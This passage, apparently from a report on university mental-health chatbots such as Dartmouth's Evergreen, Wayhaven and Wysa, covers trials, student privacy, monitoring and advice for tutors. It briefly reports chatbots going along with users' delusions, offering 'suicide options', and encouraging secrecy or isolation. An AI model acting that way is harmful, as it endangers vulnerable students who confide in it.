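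The Evergreen project is also behind schedule. In October 2025, Dartmouth planned to start a year-long trial with 200 students early in 2026. By July 2026 only 15 students were testing the app, and the team expected to reach 200 in the autumn. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, which runs the project, plans a randomised trial with 198 students and then a study of the generative version with 600. Testing before release is more than most chatbot makers do, but there is not yet evidence from Evergreen that a university can build a helpful chatbot.

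| University and system | Stage | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, scripted Evergreen | 15 testers in July 2026; trial of 198 planned | None yet |
| Dartmouth, generative Evergreen | In development; testing expected from 2027 | None yet |
| Furman, Wayhaven | In use since 2025 | 75% of 74 first-years rarely or never used it |
| Western Cape, Wysa | In use since September 2023 | About 19% adoption; no controlled test of benefit |

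The generative version will need safety tests of its own. The developers plan to base it on open-source models so that they don't send students' messages to a commercial company. This is better for privacy, but in the tests by Aquilina and colleagues, smaller open models were the most likely to go along with users' delusions.

The Dartmouth's *‘It’s free money’* (2026) reports that student employees admitted using AI to write some of Evergreen's student dialogues, against the project's rules. Lisa Marsch, who leads the project, told LearningWell that this may not matter much because peers and experts review every script. Review should catch bad advice, but it can't turn an AI-written script into an account of a student's own experience.

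### Changes to human support

Some universities are using AI where students never see it. *UTA launches AI tool to support student care* (Davison, 2026) describes a University of Texas at Arlington pilot of Lucy, a tool that reduces counsellors' paperwork. Lucy gives counsellors more time without offering students simulated empathy. The benefit depends on managers letting counsellors spend the saved hours on students instead of just increasing their caseloads.

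Houston hired three counsellors to work inside its engineering, business and science colleges the same autumn it introduced Wayhaven. It also announced a team of licensed clinicians to respond with campus police to after-hours mental health calls.

Universities can also offer human help at night, rather than leaving students with a chatbot or nobody. In November 2022, Dartmouth began offering free online counselling from an outside company, with counsellors available around the clock by video, chat or messaging. About three months later, 800 students had registered and attended 1,981 sessions, according to The Dartmouth's *UWill counseling services draw 800 student registrations since November* (2023). These figures show demand for the service, but not whether it helped students.

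### Who holds the transcript

When a student confides in ChatGPT through her own account, OpenAI holds the conversation and her university has no access to it. If the university provides the chatbot, its access depends on the contract and the design. Western Cape students open Wysa with a link or QR code and can use a pseudonym. The university sees only totals, such as the number of sessions and the times of day when people use it. Dartmouth says Evergreen's data will sit on internal servers that only the development team, not administrators, can access. Nicholas Jacobson, the technical lead, says the team will try to delete personal data after processing it.

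The word "anonymous" can be misleading. *Wayhaven AI's integration to college campuses*, an article in Wake Forest's student newspaper, Old Gold & Black, calls Wayhaven anonymous, but students there create an account with their university email address. The service could still be anonymous to the university if the company never passes on names. But someone may still be able to link a conversation to a student, and students should know who could do this and under what circumstances they would.

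Anonymity protects a student from unwanted attention, but it also prevents anyone from finding her. Khan and colleagues write that the chatbot Wysa refers high-risk cases to university counsellors or crisis services. If a student has used a pseudonym, the chatbot presumably tells her whom to contact, because no counsellor could ring her. Case Western Reserve University has the same difficulty with Sidechat, an anonymous social app for students. Its *What you need to know about using Sidechat* explains that the university typically can't initiate contact to offer help.

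If a university can read students' chatbot transcripts, people will ask why it did not act on them. The law on this is unsettled. In 2018 the highest court in Massachusetts held that a university must take reasonable measures to protect a student if it has actual knowledge of a recent suicide attempt or of stated plans or intentions to die by suicide. The case concerned what staff knew, so the court did not have to decide whether a university has actual knowledge of a stored message that nobody has read. In England, a High Court judge upheld a discrimination ruling against the University of Bristol in 2024 after a student's suicide, but did not decide whether universities owe students a general duty of care.

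Whatever the courts decide, the worst arrangement is to keep identifiable transcripts and have nobody review them. The student loses her privacy without gaining any protection, and if she died, her family could discover that the university had the transcripts all along. A university should either hold nothing that identifies her and tell her so, or employ people to respond to alerts at all hours.

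Monitoring can also drive away the students it is meant to protect. In an invented example, 50 students at serious risk would use a private chatbot, and its advice would lead 10 of them to contact a person. If staff monitored the chatbot and heard about 90% of the at-risk students using it, they would reach more than 10 as long as at least 12 of the 50 kept using it. By this count, monitoring is worthwhile even if it puts off the other 38. But those 38 may turn to ChatGPT, where staff would not hear about them. Others might stay but leave out the worst of what they feel, so staff would hear about far fewer than 90%. Many students who were never in danger would also lose a private place to talk.

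Students care about privacy. Khan and colleagues found that privacy concerns held back some Western Cape students, and a student quoted in Butler University's *Butler expands student support through new partnership with Wayhaven* valued confidentiality and not having to be vulnerable with a person. Monitoring in schools also gives reason for caution. Education Week (2021) cites its earlier finding that monitoring software had led schools to flag pupils for sending files containing the word "gay". None of this measures how many distressed university students would stop confiding in a monitored chatbot. A university could find out by comparing use before and after it introduces monitoring, provided it tells students about the change.

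Dartmouth's *Confidential Resources* lists the people, including health staff, contracted therapists and ordained clergy, who will not share what a student says without her consent unless there is imminent danger or the law requires it. A university could apply the same rule to a chatbot and state it in the first message. For less urgent worries, the chatbot could ask whether the student would like an adviser to contact her, and pass on only what she agrees to.

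### What advisers are seeing

University mental health advisers are already dealing with the results of students' private chatbot use. *The AI guidance gap is a mental health problem* (Spacey, 2026) reports a survey of 128 members of the advisers' professional network, UMHAN, covering the 2024/25 academic year. Their most common observation about AI was that the students they support were using it like a counsellor or therapist, for purposes ranging from reassurance to managing anxiety.

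Some were unsure how to respond. One had heard of students using AI as a therapist, and of one student using it as a form of self-harm. This respondent felt that advisers were "not really ahead of this". Another mentioned occasional worrying stories of AI offering "suicide options". These warnings are valuable because they come from people who know students well, but we can't judge from them how common the problem is, since the respondents were about a sixth of the network's 800 or so members and mostly meet students who are already struggling.

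In the same survey, 38% of respondents had supported students whom their university had sanctioned for using AI. Such sanctions could affect pastoral care, because students have a reason to say as little as possible about ChatGPT when the lecturer asking might also report them for using it in an essay.

### When a student mentions a chatbot

More students now confide in teaching staff, so a tutor is quite likely to hear from one who uses a chatbot for emotional support. The student who failed her exam, for example, might mention at the end of a meeting about the resit that she has been talking it all through with ChatGPT.

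The tutor could begin by asking the student what the chatbot helps with. Edinburgh advises support staff to consider the barriers that lead a student to prefer AI. If she says it is available at night, he can tell her about a night line or an online counsellor. If she says she doesn't want to bother anyone, it may help to hear that seeing her is part of his job. The surveys give a reason to ask, because students' reasons differ so much, but the claim that asking leads to better support is a professional judgement.

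He should not look shocked or tell her to stop. Edinburgh advises against suggesting that a student stop immediately, and recommends being clear and kind about the risks while adding human support. He could tell her that a chatbot knows only what she types and tends to agree with her, and make clear that he isn't asking about her coursework. This also rests on judgement, but few young people tell anyone that they ask a chatbot for such advice, and a bad reaction could easily discourage a student who does from saying more.

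Then he should listen for risk. He can ask how late at night she uses it, how she feels afterwards, who else knows, and whether it has told her anything that worried her. Surrey warns students about chatbots that encourage them to keep secrets, isolate themselves or avoid real help, and a tutor can listen for the same things. If anything suggests suicide, he should ask her about it directly, an approach supported by research, and follow the university's emergency procedure. He shouldn't promise to keep everything secret or assume that the chatbot has already alerted someone.

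If a student needs more help than her tutor can give, he should introduce her to a named person. With her agreement, he could write to an adviser while she is still in the room, so that she knows what he has said and who will reply, then ask her the following week whether they have met. A personal introduction seems likely to work better than a link, but this is mostly judgement. A university could test it by randomly assigning tutors to make introductions or send links in non-urgent cases, then comparing how many students attend.

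If she finds it hard to explain herself to the adviser, she could ask the chatbot for a short summary, correct it and bring that. This is usually better than bringing the full transcript, which may reveal more than she means to share or include private details about her flatmates.

### Peer schemes and the same money

By July 2026, Dartmouth had raised about $7 million of Evergreen's $16.5 million fundraising target. In The Dartmouth's *Senators express ‘concern’ about Evergreen.AI in DSG meeting* (2025), student senator Jude Poirier called it "dystopian" to spend $15 million on a chatbot when the college could spend a million a year on therapists. A spokesperson replied that Evergreen is not replacing any existing resource. Donors who give money for an app may not give it for salaries, and the target covers several years of research and a product that other campuses might use.

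Students' time may be a better basis for comparison. Dartmouth expected its student team to spend more than 100,000 hours on Evergreen. Divided among its roughly 4,500 undergraduates, the same hours would give each of them about 22 hours of a fellow student's company. Later students can reuse the dialogues, while the hours of company would have to be given again every year, though company can lead to a friendship in a way that a script can't.

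Some evidence supports peer schemes, since texting a fellow first-year reduced loneliness when texting a chatbot did not. People in the Cibyl study also preferred in-person mentor and buddy schemes to online ones. A matching scheme for first-years could be cheap, needing little more than a short questionnaire, a coordinator and a few organised meetings. Trained peer supporters, who listen to students in distress, cost more because they need supervision and someone to ring when a conversation frightens them.

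Peers can't replace everything a chatbot does, because they aren't always available, they may gossip, and a student who is ashamed may prefer not to tell someone she sees regularly. The texting trial also tested loneliness among ordinary first-years, not support for students who were unwell. But if a university's main concern is loneliness, the evidence better supports funding a peer scheme first. The university could test this by randomly assigning some residences to a peer scheme and others to a chatbot that costs the same, then asking students at the end of the year how lonely they are and whom they would ring in a crisis.
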